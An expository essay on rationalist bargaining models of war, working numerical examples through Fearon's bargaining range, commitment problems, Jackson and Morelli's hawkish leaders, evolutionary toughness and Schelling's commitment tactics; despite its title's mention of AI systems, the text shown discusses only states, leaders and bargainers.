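# Commitment to attack in bargaining models of war, between states and with AI systems

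## What a threat of war is worth in bargaining

Bargaining models of war treat war as a costly way of settling a dispute that the parties could also settle by agreement. Two states want the same thing, usually territory, and each could try to take it by force. What each state expects from a war affects the terms it will accept in peace, so a state can gain from having an army without using it. The economist Thomas Schelling described conflict in these terms in 1960, and much of the later work builds on a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. Most of this literature is about states, but some writers now apply the same models to AI systems.

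In these models, a state that would suffer less from a war gets better terms. This suggests that a country might benefit from choosing hawkish leaders, or from committing in advance to attack anyone who refuses its demands. How far this follows depends on details that are easier to explain clearly with numbers.

### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes two states, A and B, in dispute over a good worth 1. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole good. Each side also bears a cost of war, whether it wins or loses. On average, A therefore gets p minus its own cost from fighting, and B gets (1 − p) minus its own cost.

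Suppose A's probability of winning a war, p, is 0.6, each side's cost of war is 0.1, and A currently holds 0.4 of the good and B holds 0.6. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers war only if A's share would exceed 0.7, which would leave B less than 0.3. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. This bargaining range runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

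The model measures the cost of war as a fraction of the disputed good's value. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, gives an example in money: a territory worth $10 billion, a 65 per cent chance that A wins it, and a war that would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion. In Fearon's units those costs are 0.2 and 0.1. If the territory were worth only $5 billion, the same war would cost 0.4 and 0.2. As Fearon notes, two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense even if neither expects much damage. A hawkish leader, in the model, is mostly one with a low cost of war. A's cost can fall either because its weapons have improved or because its leaders have come to want the territory more.

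A deal within the range is available if three assumptions hold. First, there is a true probability that A wins, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling so much that it prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half (Fearon thinks Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the good can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. Fearon doubts that the third assumption often fails, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

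### Why war is then a puzzle

Two states can both expect to gain from a war and still have bargains that each would prefer to fighting. In Slantchev's example, they dispute territory worth $10 billion. A expects a net $4.5 billion from fighting and B expects a net $2.5 billion. If each receives that much without a war, $3 billion is left over, and sharing it in any proportion leaves both better off than fighting. The same holds for any positive costs of war. The common explanation that each side expects to come out ahead is therefore not enough. An explanation of war between rational states has to show what stops them from finding one of these bargains or keeping to it, and Fearon complains that most earlier writers did not try to do this.

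Fearon thinks two answers hold up. One is private information, together with a motive to misrepresent it. A state knows things about its own strength and costs that its opponent does not, and it cannot credibly announce them, since a weak state would make the same announcement. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, B puts its own at 0.5, and war has costs of 0.1 for each, then A will insist on at least 0.7 and B on at least 0.4, and no division satisfies both. Fearon finds something like this in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even, provided it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region but could hardly share what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the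 war plan would have spoiled it.

The other answer is the commitment problem. Both sides know everything relevant and a bargain exists, but at least one of them would break it later, and no court or police force can stop a state from doing so. One source of this problem is a large first-mover advantage. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and only 0.45 if B does, with costs still at 0.1 each. A needs a peaceful share of at least 0.65 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 0.45 to leave A alone. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so one of them will want to strike under any division. Another source is a shift in power. If A is growing stronger, B can foresee that A will ask for more later, and A cannot credibly promise otherwise, so B may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon applies this to 1914, when German leaders feared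 the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

Fearon also considers whether wars happen because the parties cannot divide the good in dispute, and finds this explanation logically possible but less convincing. Powell goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and argues that this is also a commitment problem. Even when the prize is indivisible, both sides prefer some agreements to war, such as a lottery, but the loser could still fight.

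### Being unable to promise peace, and binding oneself to attack

The literature uses the word "commitment" in two senses that are often confused. Slantchev's lecture *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005) defines credible commitment as the ability to make credible promises and threats. A state has a commitment problem when it wants to promise its opponent that it will keep the peace on agreed terms but cannot make that promise credible. A state commits to attack when it makes a threat credible by taking a binding step, before the other side answers a demand, that ensures it will attack if the demand is refused.

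A commitment problem can cause a war that both sides would have made concessions to avoid, while a state that commits itself to attack hopes to get better terms without a war. Such a commitment can even solve a commitment problem, as in a case Fearon mentions. In his model of shifting power, the declining state B attacks early because it knows it will give way later, when A is stronger and demands more. If B could bind itself now to fight later rather than accept the larger demands, its bargaining position would not decline, and it would have no reason to attack today.

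*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) defines commitment in Schelling's words, as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". A state normally wants to keep its options open, but here it gains by giving up the option to call off an attack, because its opponent then has to plan around that attack.

### What a threat wins without any binding

A needs to bind itself only if B would not otherwise believe its threat. A threat is credible if the threatener would want to carry it out after a refusal. Powell includes this in his version of the model by adding a status quo, the division that stands if neither state attacks or concedes. He calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo. Only one of the two states can be dissatisfied at a time, because the status quo must then lie outside the bargaining range, and it can lie beyond only one end of that range.

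In the running example A is dissatisfied, because it holds 0.4 and expects 0.5 from a war. It would attack if B offered nothing, and B knows this. In Powell's game B makes the offer, and its best offer is the smallest one that keeps A from attacking. B therefore raises A's share from 0.4 to 0.5. B keeps 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it started with but more than the 0.3 it could expect from fighting. B gets the whole 0.2 that the two sides save by avoiding war, because A gets exactly what it expected from fighting.

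If both costs fall to zero, war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and the bargaining range shrinks to the single point 0.6. B then has to raise A's share from 0.4 to 0.6, whoever makes the offers, because that is the only division that neither side would rather fight over. A wins this concession without any commitment to attack. The concession equals the share A could win on average by fighting minus the share it already holds, so A would have gained nothing if it had started with 0.6.

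This result depends on an assumption about risk, because a low cost of war makes a threat believable only to the extent that the leaders making it will accept the chance of losing everything. Fearon points out that when both sides dislike risk, some bargains remain better than war even if war costs nothing, because each side prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average. In the running example, suppose that each side values a share at its square root, so that half of the good is worth about 0.71 of the whole. A costless war is still worth 0.6 to A, but the 0.4 it already holds is now worth about 0.63. A would rather keep what it has than fight, so its threat is not believable and B need not concede.

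Finally, let A's cost be 0.3 and B's 0.1. The bargaining range is wider than before, from 0.3 to 0.7, and now includes the status quo of 0.4. A expects only 0.3 from war, less than the 0.4 it already has, so it will not attack if B refuses its demands. B therefore concedes nothing, whatever A threatens. A still has the same 60 per cent chance of winning as in the earlier cases, so military advantage alone is not enough to gain a concession.

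Powell doubts how far the full-information account can be trusted. It implies that as long as fighting is costly, a satisfied state always prefers to concede enough to a dissatisfied one to avoid war, however large the concession. He finds this hard to reconcile with Britain's behavior in 1939. The more certain British leaders became about what Hitler wanted, the less willing they were to give it to him, and a few days before the war the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the Prime Minister that he saw no way of accommodating a German demand for land in the east. Powell's own explanation includes the cost of deterring an attack year after year. The numbers above are for a single demand that settles the matter. A state has more to lose by conceding if it expects the concession to lead to another demand. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands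 to the Soviet Union largely because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

### What binding oneself adds

Now suppose that A can name a share and bind itself, before B answers, to fight if B refuses. War then follows a refusal automatically, so A's willingness to fight no longer matters. B compares what A leaves it with the 0.3 it expects from a war, and will accept any share for A up to 0.7. Baliga and Sjöström state the general result that, when both sides know everything and only one can commit, the other side gets the smallest share that it does not think worse than war.

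| A's cost | B's cost | Bargaining range | A's share when B makes the offer | A's share when A binds itself | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 (no concession) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With costs of 0.1 each, A's threat is already credible, and by binding itself to carry it out, A can raise its share from the bottom of the bargaining range to the top. This gain of 0.2, the sum of the two costs, is the most that binding can add to a credible threat. It will often add less. If the two sides would otherwise have split the savings from peace evenly, A would have had 0.6 without any commitment and would gain only 0.1. When war is costless for both sides, there are no savings to divide and A gains nothing by binding itself.

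Commitment is worth most to a state whose threat to attack would not otherwise be believed. If B's cost of war is fixed at 0.1 and A's rises from zero, A's gain from committing to attack starts at 0.1 and rises one for one with A's cost until that cost reaches 0.2, where A no longer prefers war to its 0.4. Beyond that, the gain stays at 0.3, however high A's cost. One might expect the state with the lower cost of war to be the one that threatens, but it gains less from commitment because it can already get most of what a threat can bring without it, while a state with a high cost can get nothing.

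Binding itself to attack also becomes more dangerous for A as its cost of war rises. If B refuses for some reason outside the model, a bound A has to fight. With costs of 0.1 each, A then expects 0.5, which is no worse than the offer B would have made. If A's own cost is 0.3, it expects 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 it could have kept by staying quiet, and if its cost is 0.5, it expects 0.1.

Fearon's own bargaining game contains a commitment of this sort, though it is easy to miss. A takes a share without asking, and B must either go to war to reverse the seizure or accept it. With full information, A takes p plus B's cost, 0.7 in the example, and B acquiesces. A's own cost does not affect the result, because the seizure leaves B to decide whether to start a war. A would therefore get 0.7 even with a cost of 0.3, although at that cost it would never have started a war to get it. For this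 to work, A must also be unable to retreat. If A could withdraw its troops once B mobilised, it would, since withdrawing would give it 0.4 and fighting only 0.3, and B would therefore mobilise. Baliga and Sjöström accordingly treat a take-it-or-leave-it proposal as a commitment in itself, and suggest as one reason for believing it that retreat from occupied land may mean losing too much prestige. Anyone who cites Fearon's model to show that a stronger side can extract p plus B's cost is assuming that this side has found some way to make retreat impossible. In Powell's game, where B makes the offers and A has to attack to change anything, the same A with the same costs gets nothing.

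Real governments do not have a device that launches wars by itself, but they can make it harder for themselves to back down. Slantchev mentions leaders who declare a piece of territory indivisible, or who make any compromise depend on a referendum that may well fail. Earlier work mostly explained such public threats as a way for leaders to prove their determination. Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, show with a formal model that public commitments can serve as bargaining leverage even when both sides have full information and leaders therefore have nothing to prove.

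### Which costs matter, and for whom

A's cost of war sets the bottom of the range, which is the least A will accept. If that cost falls from 0.1 to zero, the bottom rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the top stays at 0.7. B's cost sets the top, which is the most A can extract. If B's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the top rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and the bottom does not change. A low cost for A makes A's threat believable, while a low cost for B limits what A can win even with a perfectly believable threat. Statements such as "cheap war helps the threatener" are therefore incomplete until one knows whose cost is low.

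Hawkishness and commitment therefore affect different ends of the bargaining range. If A's leader gives less weight to the costs of war, the smallest share A will accept rises, reaching 0.6 if the leader counts those costs as zero. If A instead binds itself to attack unless its demand is met, it can demand 0.7, the top of the range, regardless of the smallest share it would otherwise accept. Either way, A gains only what B loses, because their shares add up to 1 as long as peace holds.

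B therefore has good reason to respond, but the calculations so far have let it only accept or refuse. It could bind itself too. When each side's cost is 0.1, B can hold A to 0.5 by binding itself first to concede no more than that. It cannot hold A to 0.4, because A would then prefer to attack. If both bind themselves to incompatible demands, they fight. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, war becomes an equilibrium outcome once both sides use public commitments for leverage, even though neither is uncertain about anything. With A's cost at 0.3 and B's at 0.1, such a war leaves each with an expected 0.3, down from 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. B could also buy arms, which would lower A's chance of winning or raise A's cost, and so remove B's reason to concede.

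The main disagreement is over how much the opponent's response matters. On one view, a state can win concessions without fighting if its leaders mind war less or can commit themselves to attacking. On the other, an opponent who anticipates this will arm, commit first, or refuse on principle, until hawkishness and commitment gain the state nothing it could not have had without them.

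## The case that bargaining rewards hawkish leaders and dispositions

A country's leaders decide whether it fights, and they may weigh the gains and costs of war differently from their citizens. A leader who minds the costs less will hold out for more, so citizens who dislike war may get better terms by choosing a leader who is more willing to fight than they are. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means appointing an agent with different preferences from one's own because of how the other side will respond.

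### Political bias

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, turned this idea into a model that later writers have extended and criticised. They measure a leader's hawkish bias by dividing the share of the gains from war that the leader would receive by the share of the country's wealth that the leader has at risk. A ruler who owns 10 per cent of the country's wealth and would keep 30 per cent of any spoils has a bias of 3. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1 and weighs war as the country as a whole does. Bias can also come from gains other than money, since generals may gain power from a war and a president may expect an easier re-election during one. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance if the leader would lose office after a defeat.

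The two countries in this model do not divide a single prize. Each has its own wealth, a war costs each a fraction C of that wealth whether it wins or loses, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. If no payment is on offer, a leader wants war when

b × p × G × w′ > [C + (1 − p) × G] × w

where b is the leader's bias, p the chance of winning, w the country's own wealth and w′ the other country's. The left side is the expected spoils multiplied by the bias. The right side is the expected loss, including the cost of war.

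Two unbiased leaders never both want a war, because what one country expects to win the other expects to lose, and both also bear costs. But one of them may want it. Suppose a country with a wealth of 50 faces one with 100, the odds are even, C is 0.1 and G is 0.4. The poorer country expects spoils of 20 and a loss of 15, so it gains 5 on average by attacking. The richer one expects a net loss of 20. Any payment between 5 and 20 leaves both better off than war. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased countries never fight if they can pay each other and the recipient can bind itself to keep the peace afterwards. They offer this to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders are less biased on average. Two democracies with strongly biased leaders could still go to war.

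Jackson and Morelli count territory, control of the seas and trade concessions as payments, as well as money. Their examples include the partitions of Poland in 1772 and 1795 and the iron that Sweden supplied to Hitler's Germany.

### Choosing a hawk

In their main example, both countries have a wealth of 100 and each is equally likely to win a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A leader wants war if the expected spoils of 20, multiplied by the leader's bias, exceed the expected loss of 30, which requires a bias above 1.5. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid war, because that is the country's average net loss from fighting.

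The citizens of each country now choose a leader with a bias of either 1 or 3. A leader with a bias of 3 will attack unless the other country pays at least 10, which is the most an unbiased leader will pay. The table gives the average wealth of each country for every pair of leaders, with Country 1 first.

| | Country 2 chooses bias 1 | Country 2 chooses bias 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 chooses bias 1 | 100, 100 (peace, no payment) | 90, 110 (Country 1 pays 10) |
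| Country 1 chooses bias 3 | 110, 90 (Country 2 pays 10) | 90, 90 (war) |

If the other country has an unbiased leader, citizens gain 10 without a war by choosing a hawk. When both leaders are unbiased, either country would want to switch to a hawk, so the outcome is not stable. Jackson and Morelli compare the situation to the game of Hawk-Dove, in which one player is aggressive and the other gives way, and say that the only type of equilibrium here is one hawk facing one unbiased leader.

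The table supports that conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Citizens who face a hawk end up with 90 whether their own leader pays or fights, so they have no reason to prefer a leader who pays. Both countries choosing hawks and going to war is therefore also an equilibrium, though a weak one. A slightly milder hawk, with a bias of 2.5, avoids this by settling for 8, which leaves the other country with 92 if it pays and 90 if it fights.

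To win a concession in this example, a leader has to overrate the spoils of war relative to what the country could lose. A leader who only ignored the cost of war would see expected spoils of 20 and an expected loss of 20, would be indifferent between war and peace, and would extract nothing. The concession grows with the bias, from zero at a bias of 1.5 to 5 at a bias of 2 and 10 at a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 3 gets everything that an unbiased opponent would pay, which is as much as a binding commitment to attack could have won. A leader with a higher bias asks for more than the opponent will pay, and the two countries fight.

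### When both countries choose freely

If citizens can choose any bias, they can also use a hawkish leader for defence. By Jackson and Morelli's formula, a leader with a bias of 1.25 pays at most 5 to avoid war, so the other country does best with a leader who has a bias of 2 and will accept 5. A leader with a bias of 1.5 pays nothing. If both countries have leaders with a bias of 1.5, neither country attacks or pays, and the citizens of each keep their 100.

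Their Proposition 5 covers all these cases. As long as neither side is certain to win, some equilibrium without war exists, and in every such equilibrium both leaders have a bias of at least 1 and at least one has a bias above 1. In the example, these equilibria range from biases of 3 and 1, with a payment of 10, to biases of 1.5 each, with no payment. The proposition therefore supports the claim that bargaining gives countries a reason to choose hawks, but it does not show that the hawks win anything. Which equilibrium occurs depends on something outside the simultaneous choice, such as which country picks its leader first. A country that picks first chooses the strongest bias that still avoids war and collects the 10.

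In other equilibria, both countries choose leaders so extreme that no payment could prevent a war. Jackson and Morelli find these equilibria less reasonable, because a country chooses such a leader only when it expects the other to do the same.

War becomes a greater risk when citizens must choose a leader before they know what the leader will face. In a second example, the winner takes either 40 or 60 from the loser, and Country 1 chooses its leader without knowing which. If the spoils are 40, a leader with a bias of 3 is the best choice, as before. If they are 60, that leader demands almost 17, but the other country will still pay no more than 10, so they fight. A leader with a bias of 2 never causes a war, but collects only 5 when the spoils are 40.

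Suppose the chance of the lower spoils is 90 per cent. The hawk with a bias of 3 leaves Country 1 with 108 on average, and the milder leader leaves it with 105.5. The citizens therefore choose the stronger hawk, who will take them into a war 10 per cent of the time. They switch to the milder leader once the chance of the higher spoils rises above 20 per cent, so in this example they never accept a risk of war above 20 per cent. Country 2 has 90 on average when it faces the stronger hawk, whatever happens.

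### What the hawk's gain depends on

All of this assumes the threatened country can make a payment. If it cannot, a leader decides only whether to fight, and citizens want that decision made as they would make it themselves. Jackson and Morelli find that citizens then always prefer an unbiased leader. They conclude that the possibility of payments and enforceable treaties may be an indirect cause of war, since it gives countries a reason to choose leaders who sometimes start one.

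The recipient of a payment must also keep its promise not to attack. The payment makes it richer and possibly stronger, so if it cannot bind itself, it may attack anyway. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a hawkish leader faces an unbiased one, both countries again have 100, and the unbiased leader is willing to pay 10. A payment of 10 would raise the hawk's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, and the hawk would take the money and attack. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace. Here the hawk's country would do better if it could commit to restraint, so the commitment problem lowers the reward for hawkishness.

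Even unbiased countries can fight if they can't make binding promises. Jackson and Morelli give the example of a country with a wealth of 1 facing one with a wealth of 10. Each has an even chance of winning, regardless of wealth. War costs each country 10% of its wealth, and the loser also gives up 20% of its wealth to the winner. The rich country would pay up to 1.9 to avoid war, but the poor one would still gain by attacking after receiving that much. Removing that incentive would take a payment of about 2.7.

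The leader may also keep much of the concession. Jackson and Morelli assume that leaders take the same share of a payment as of the spoils of war. If the ruler who owns 10 per cent of the wealth and takes 30 per cent of the gains wins a payment of 10, the other citizens get 7. They still gain, but by less than the table suggests. They would gain more under a leader who wanted glory and left them the money.

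### Leaders who stay in office

The model so far covers a single crisis. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* (Krainin and Slinkman, 2017) extends it to a leader who stays in power and bargains repeatedly. It finds that a country that can select its leader will always select one biased towards war, whereas Jackson and Morelli claimed this only of at least one of the two countries. War sometimes breaks out only after a long delay. When power is uneven, a country may select an aggressive leader who eventually takes it into a war. Krainin and Slinkman suggest that the same could happen in civil wars, where an especially weak rebel group might choose an aggressive leader to bargain with the government.

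Because of the delay, anyone judging a hawkish leader by results may see several years of good terms and no fighting before the choice of that leader leads to war.

Bias may also change while a leader is in power. Jackson and Morelli point out that a leader who takes a large share of the spoils comes to own a larger share of the country, and so has more to lose in the next war. In their main example, if a ruler with a bias of 3 wins a war, the ruler's share of the country's wealth rises from 10 to about 16 per cent, and the bias falls to about 1.9. On this account, winning makes greedy leaders less hawkish, but it would not have that effect on a leader whose bias came from a love of glory.

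### Dispositions that spread

Toughness can spread even if nobody deliberately chooses a hawk. If tough bargainers do better than others, people may imitate them, or they may survive and multiply. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, study a population in which people meet at random to bargain and the more successful dispositions spread. They identify a class of bargaining procedures under which everyone ends up moderately tough.

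In *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004) model a buyer and a seller who each have a private valuation of a good, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each names a price, and they trade only if the buyer's price is high enough. While bargaining, a tough seller comes to feel that the good is worth more than it is, and a tough buyer that it is worth less. Toughness makes the trade fail more often, but it gets the tough party a better price when the trade succeeds.

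By their formulas, each side earns about 0.070 on average if neither is tough. If one side is tough, misjudging the good's value by 0.1, it earns 0.074 and the other earns 0.051. If both are tough, each earns 0.054. Each side therefore does better by being tough whether or not the other is, and in the only equilibrium both are tough by 0.1. Both are then worse off than if neither were tough. The chance of a trade falls from 28 to 18 per cent, and their combined gains fall by almost a quarter.

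This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas in Jackson and Morelli's example a country gains nothing by choosing a hawkish leader when its opponent has one. The two cases differ because moderate toughness prevents only the least valuable trades, while two leaders with a bias of 3 fight every time. A failed trade also costs the buyer and seller only the profit they would have made, while a failed negotiation between states may lead to a war that leaves both with less than they started with.

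For toughness to spread, the other side must observe it. In the trading example, both bargainers know how tough the other is, although neither knows the other's valuation. An opponent who can see toughness adjusts the price offered. If toughness were invisible, the opponent would treat tough and soft bargainers alike, and a tough one would merely lose some profitable trades. The argument about leaders also requires observability, since Jackson and Morelli assume that each country knows the other leader's bias.

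Visible toughness invites imitation, because a bargainer who merely pretended to be tough would get the concessions without the lost trades. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* sets out a related objection. Newcomers can invade any population that behaves inefficiently if they treat its members as those members treat each other, but cooperate among themselves. A population of tough bargainers would be vulnerable to such an invasion. The reply is that this two-part behaviour is more complicated to learn and carry out than a simple disposition, which may survive if complexity is a large enough disadvantage.

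Anything that makes agreement more valuable raises the reward for toughness. Heifetz and colleagues consider an outside body that pays both sides when they reach a deal, such as an aid donor whose money is conditional on a peace settlement. The payment makes deals more likely but also makes the bargainers tougher. In their example, the subsidy that maximises the bargainers' total gains raises toughness from 0.1 to about 0.17. This subsidy has to be twice as large as it would be if the bargainers' attitudes did not change.

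*A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) lets attitudes to conflict evolve within a standard bargaining model. Irrationally tough actors get better bargains but fight more wasteful conflicts, and the attitudes that evolve inevitably lead to some fighting. So a militaristic disposition can spread even though the population that has it suffers wars it could have avoided.

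The other study, Konrad and Morath's *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2013), shows that evolution in a small group of states favours refusing peaceful shares that a self-interested state would accept. Survival in a small group depends on doing better than the others, and a state can do that by fighting a war that hurts a rival more than itself. In the extreme case of only two equally strong states, the model's assumptions imply that each refuses any share below half, although a state that cared only about its own gains would accept a quarter. But chance sets the share on offer in this model, so no opponent improves an offer because it faces a militaristic state. The disposition spreads because it damages rivals, and the result does not support the idea that it wins concessions.

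### Buying off one's own leader

Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem* challenges the argument's starting point. If war is bad for the country as a whole but good for the people who decide, the rest of the country could pay those people to keep the peace. We would then have to explain why groups within one state fail to reach a bargain, just as we have to explain why two states fight when both could gain from one.

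The objection works against Jackson and Morelli's hawk, the ruler who owns 10 per cent of the country's wealth and would keep 30 per cent of the spoils. In the main example, this ruler gains 3 on average from a war, while the other citizens lose 13. They would therefore pay the ruler 4 not to go to war. If the other country knows this, it can refuse to pay the 10 and leave the citizens to pay their ruler instead. Easy payments within the country would thus prevent both the war and the concession.

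In Davis's own model, a government cares about two groups, one of which receives what a war yields and the other what a peace yields. The government can then tax one group to benefit the other. If nothing is lost in the transfer, the government always prefers the peaceful bargain, however much more it cares about the group that gains from war. It may still choose war if taxes waste part of what they raise, or if it is politically awkward to take money from soldiers and give it to the managers of arms companies.

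By Davis's formula these losses have to be large. Suppose that the state would have 140 after a victory and 60 after a defeat, that the odds are even, and that war costs each side 10. Suppose also that the government gives the group that gains from war three times the weight of the group that gains from peace, and that taxing the group that gains from war wastes nothing. The government then chooses war only if more than about 34 per cent of the money it moves from the second group to the first is lost. With a weight of ten the figure is 29 per cent, and no weight brings it below about 27. The losses have to be this large partly because both groups in the model dislike risk, which makes war less attractive to them.

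Smaller losses matter when a state does not know its opponent's cost of war, because it must then weigh better terms against a greater risk of refusal. Davis finds that making the supporters of war harder to compensate leads the state to demand more and fight more often. Difficulty in taxing those supporters has the opposite effect.

Jackson and Morelli partly concede the point. They write that the parties would reach an efficient outcome if everyone involved could make payments and keep every promise, so war requires some imperfection in bargaining. The objection does not defeat the case for hawks, because compensation within a country is rarely free, and a leader who wants glory may not accept money instead. But a hawk helps a country in bargaining only if its citizens would find it hard to pay their leader to keep the peace, and under those same conditions they cannot stop a war they don't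 want.

### A hawk who has not yet taken office

The opponent may also act before the hawk takes power. *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) considers a country with a dovish leader who may soon lose power to a hawk. Its opponent knows that the present leader wants peace but that the successor could demand better terms. If a war is likely to settle the dispute permanently, the opponent may attack the dove to secure a settlement that the hawk cannot reopen. This is the commitment problem caused by shifting power, except that the shift comes from a change of leader.

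Wolford's hawks are better at winning wars, whereas Jackson and Morelli's biased leaders only want them more. A merely biased leader can still provoke an attack, however. In Jackson and Morelli's example, the threatened country loses 10 on average from a war, the same as from one payment, so it gains nothing by fighting to avoid a single demand. But if it expects the hawk to make further demands that a war now would prevent, it loses less by attacking first.

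The prospect of a hawkish successor does not always provoke an attack. Wolford notes that in other models it makes foreign states more accommodating towards the dove in office. A successor can renegotiate what an incumbent has agreed, as *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford 2012) also assumes, and the terms a leader gets in a crisis affect whether that leader stays in power. A foreign state that fears the hawk therefore has a reason to help the dove stay. Citizens might then benefit from having a dove in government and a hawk in opposition, provided their foreign opponent does not think a decisive war would protect it better.

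### If war costs nothing

The hawk's gain comes from the costs that war would impose, so it shrinks as those costs fall for both sides. If war in the main example costs each country 5, an unbiased leader will give up at most 5 to avoid it, and a hawk with a bias of about 1.7 can obtain the full 5. If war costs nothing, an unbiased leader with even odds of winning loses nothing on average by fighting, so they will concede nothing, and a hawk who makes a demand anyway gets a war.

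A stronger country can still win a concession when war is costless, as in the earlier example, but a hawkish leader cannot win a larger one, because there are no costs to disregard. If Country 1 would win 60 per cent of the time, an unbiased leader already gets the 8 that the country expects to gain from a war, and the other country refuses a more hawkish leader who insists on 9.

The exception is dislike of risk, which Jackson and Morelli leave out. A costless war at even odds leaves a country with either 140 or 60. If the threatened country values wealth at its square root, as in the earlier example, it finds that gamble no better than a certain 96, so it would pay about 4 to avoid the war. A leader who does not dislike risk could collect that payment, even though the war would destroy nothing.

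## The case for committing first to attack

A hawkish leader wins concessions because the other side believes the leader would rather fight than back down. A leader who would much rather back down can also win concessions by giving up the ability to back down. Schelling (1956) made this argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* and illustrated it with the sale of a house.

### The first firm offer

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, and would take $16,000 if he could get no more. The buyer can declare that he will pay at most $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Even a price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him.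 His declaration is now true because the bet changed his incentives. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and he will sell unless, as Schelling allows, he is angry enough to keep it out of spite.

A state that binds itself to attack unless it gets what it demands is in the buyer's position. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident after the other party no longer could. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other sees it, the other has to give way. A state that can no longer call off its attack likewise leaves its opponent with the last chance to prevent the war.

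The side making the threat need not be strong or want a war, because it gains from the threat rather than the fighting. Schelling adds that the more certain a state is to carry out its threat, the less likely it is to have to. On this reasoning, a peaceful government with a good way of binding itself to its threat could serve its citizens as well as a leader who undervalues the costs of war.

### What the buyer needs

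The seller has to learn of the bet while he can still act on it. If he never hears of it, the buyer has only lost the freedom to pay more. People who expect a threat can therefore protect themselves by being hard to reach. Schelling notes that a kidnapper who cannot contact the victim's family cannot expect a ransom. But being hard to reach helps only before the threatener has committed himself. After that, he is bound even if his message doesn't reach them, and both sides will suffer.

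The bet also has to be binding, and Schelling points out that the buyer may be able to get out of it. The third person collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer will not do. The seller can therefore offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third person does best to accept, and the buyer is then no longer committed. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that the seller would find it too expensive to deal with them all. Davis's objection to the case for hawks, that citizens could pay their own leader to keep the peace, has the same form. In both cases, the commitment fails because everyone with a stake in it can join the negotiation.

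Even a visible and irrevocable bet fails if the seller has already bound himself. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as final. Whoever makes such an offer first wins, whether the buyer at $16,000 or the seller at $19,000. Now suppose the two bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer on signing, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. If the buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller's letter at $19,000 is already in the post, there is no sale, although any price between the two would have suited both and neither was wrong about what the house was worth to the other.

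Baliga and Sjöström give the example of a war that started this way in the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. The French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts to claim disputed land. Local commanders acted in ways neither government had foreseen, their forces clashed, and neither side could back down. According to the historian Baliga and Sjöström follow, neither government had wanted to fight.

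### How states bind themselves

Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to make commitments of this kind. States have to improvise, and the easiest method is a public pledge. If diplomats arrange for critics at home to accuse them of appeasement over every small concession, they make themselves unable to concede. This works only if the public sees both the opening demand and the final terms, so an opponent without a comparable public will prefer to negotiate in secret.

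Pledges of this kind are often imprecise. Schelling argues that a commitment to a principle is more convincing than a commitment to a number. A union can hardly persuade an employer that it will strike for exactly $2.07½ an hour, but it can insist on a formula for sharing profits that happens to yield this figure. But people can reinterpret principles. If the employer can show that a lower offer also respects the formula, the union is no longer bound to refuse it. After a threat has failed, both sides want to find such a way out, and an opponent who can see one in advance will not take the threat seriously.

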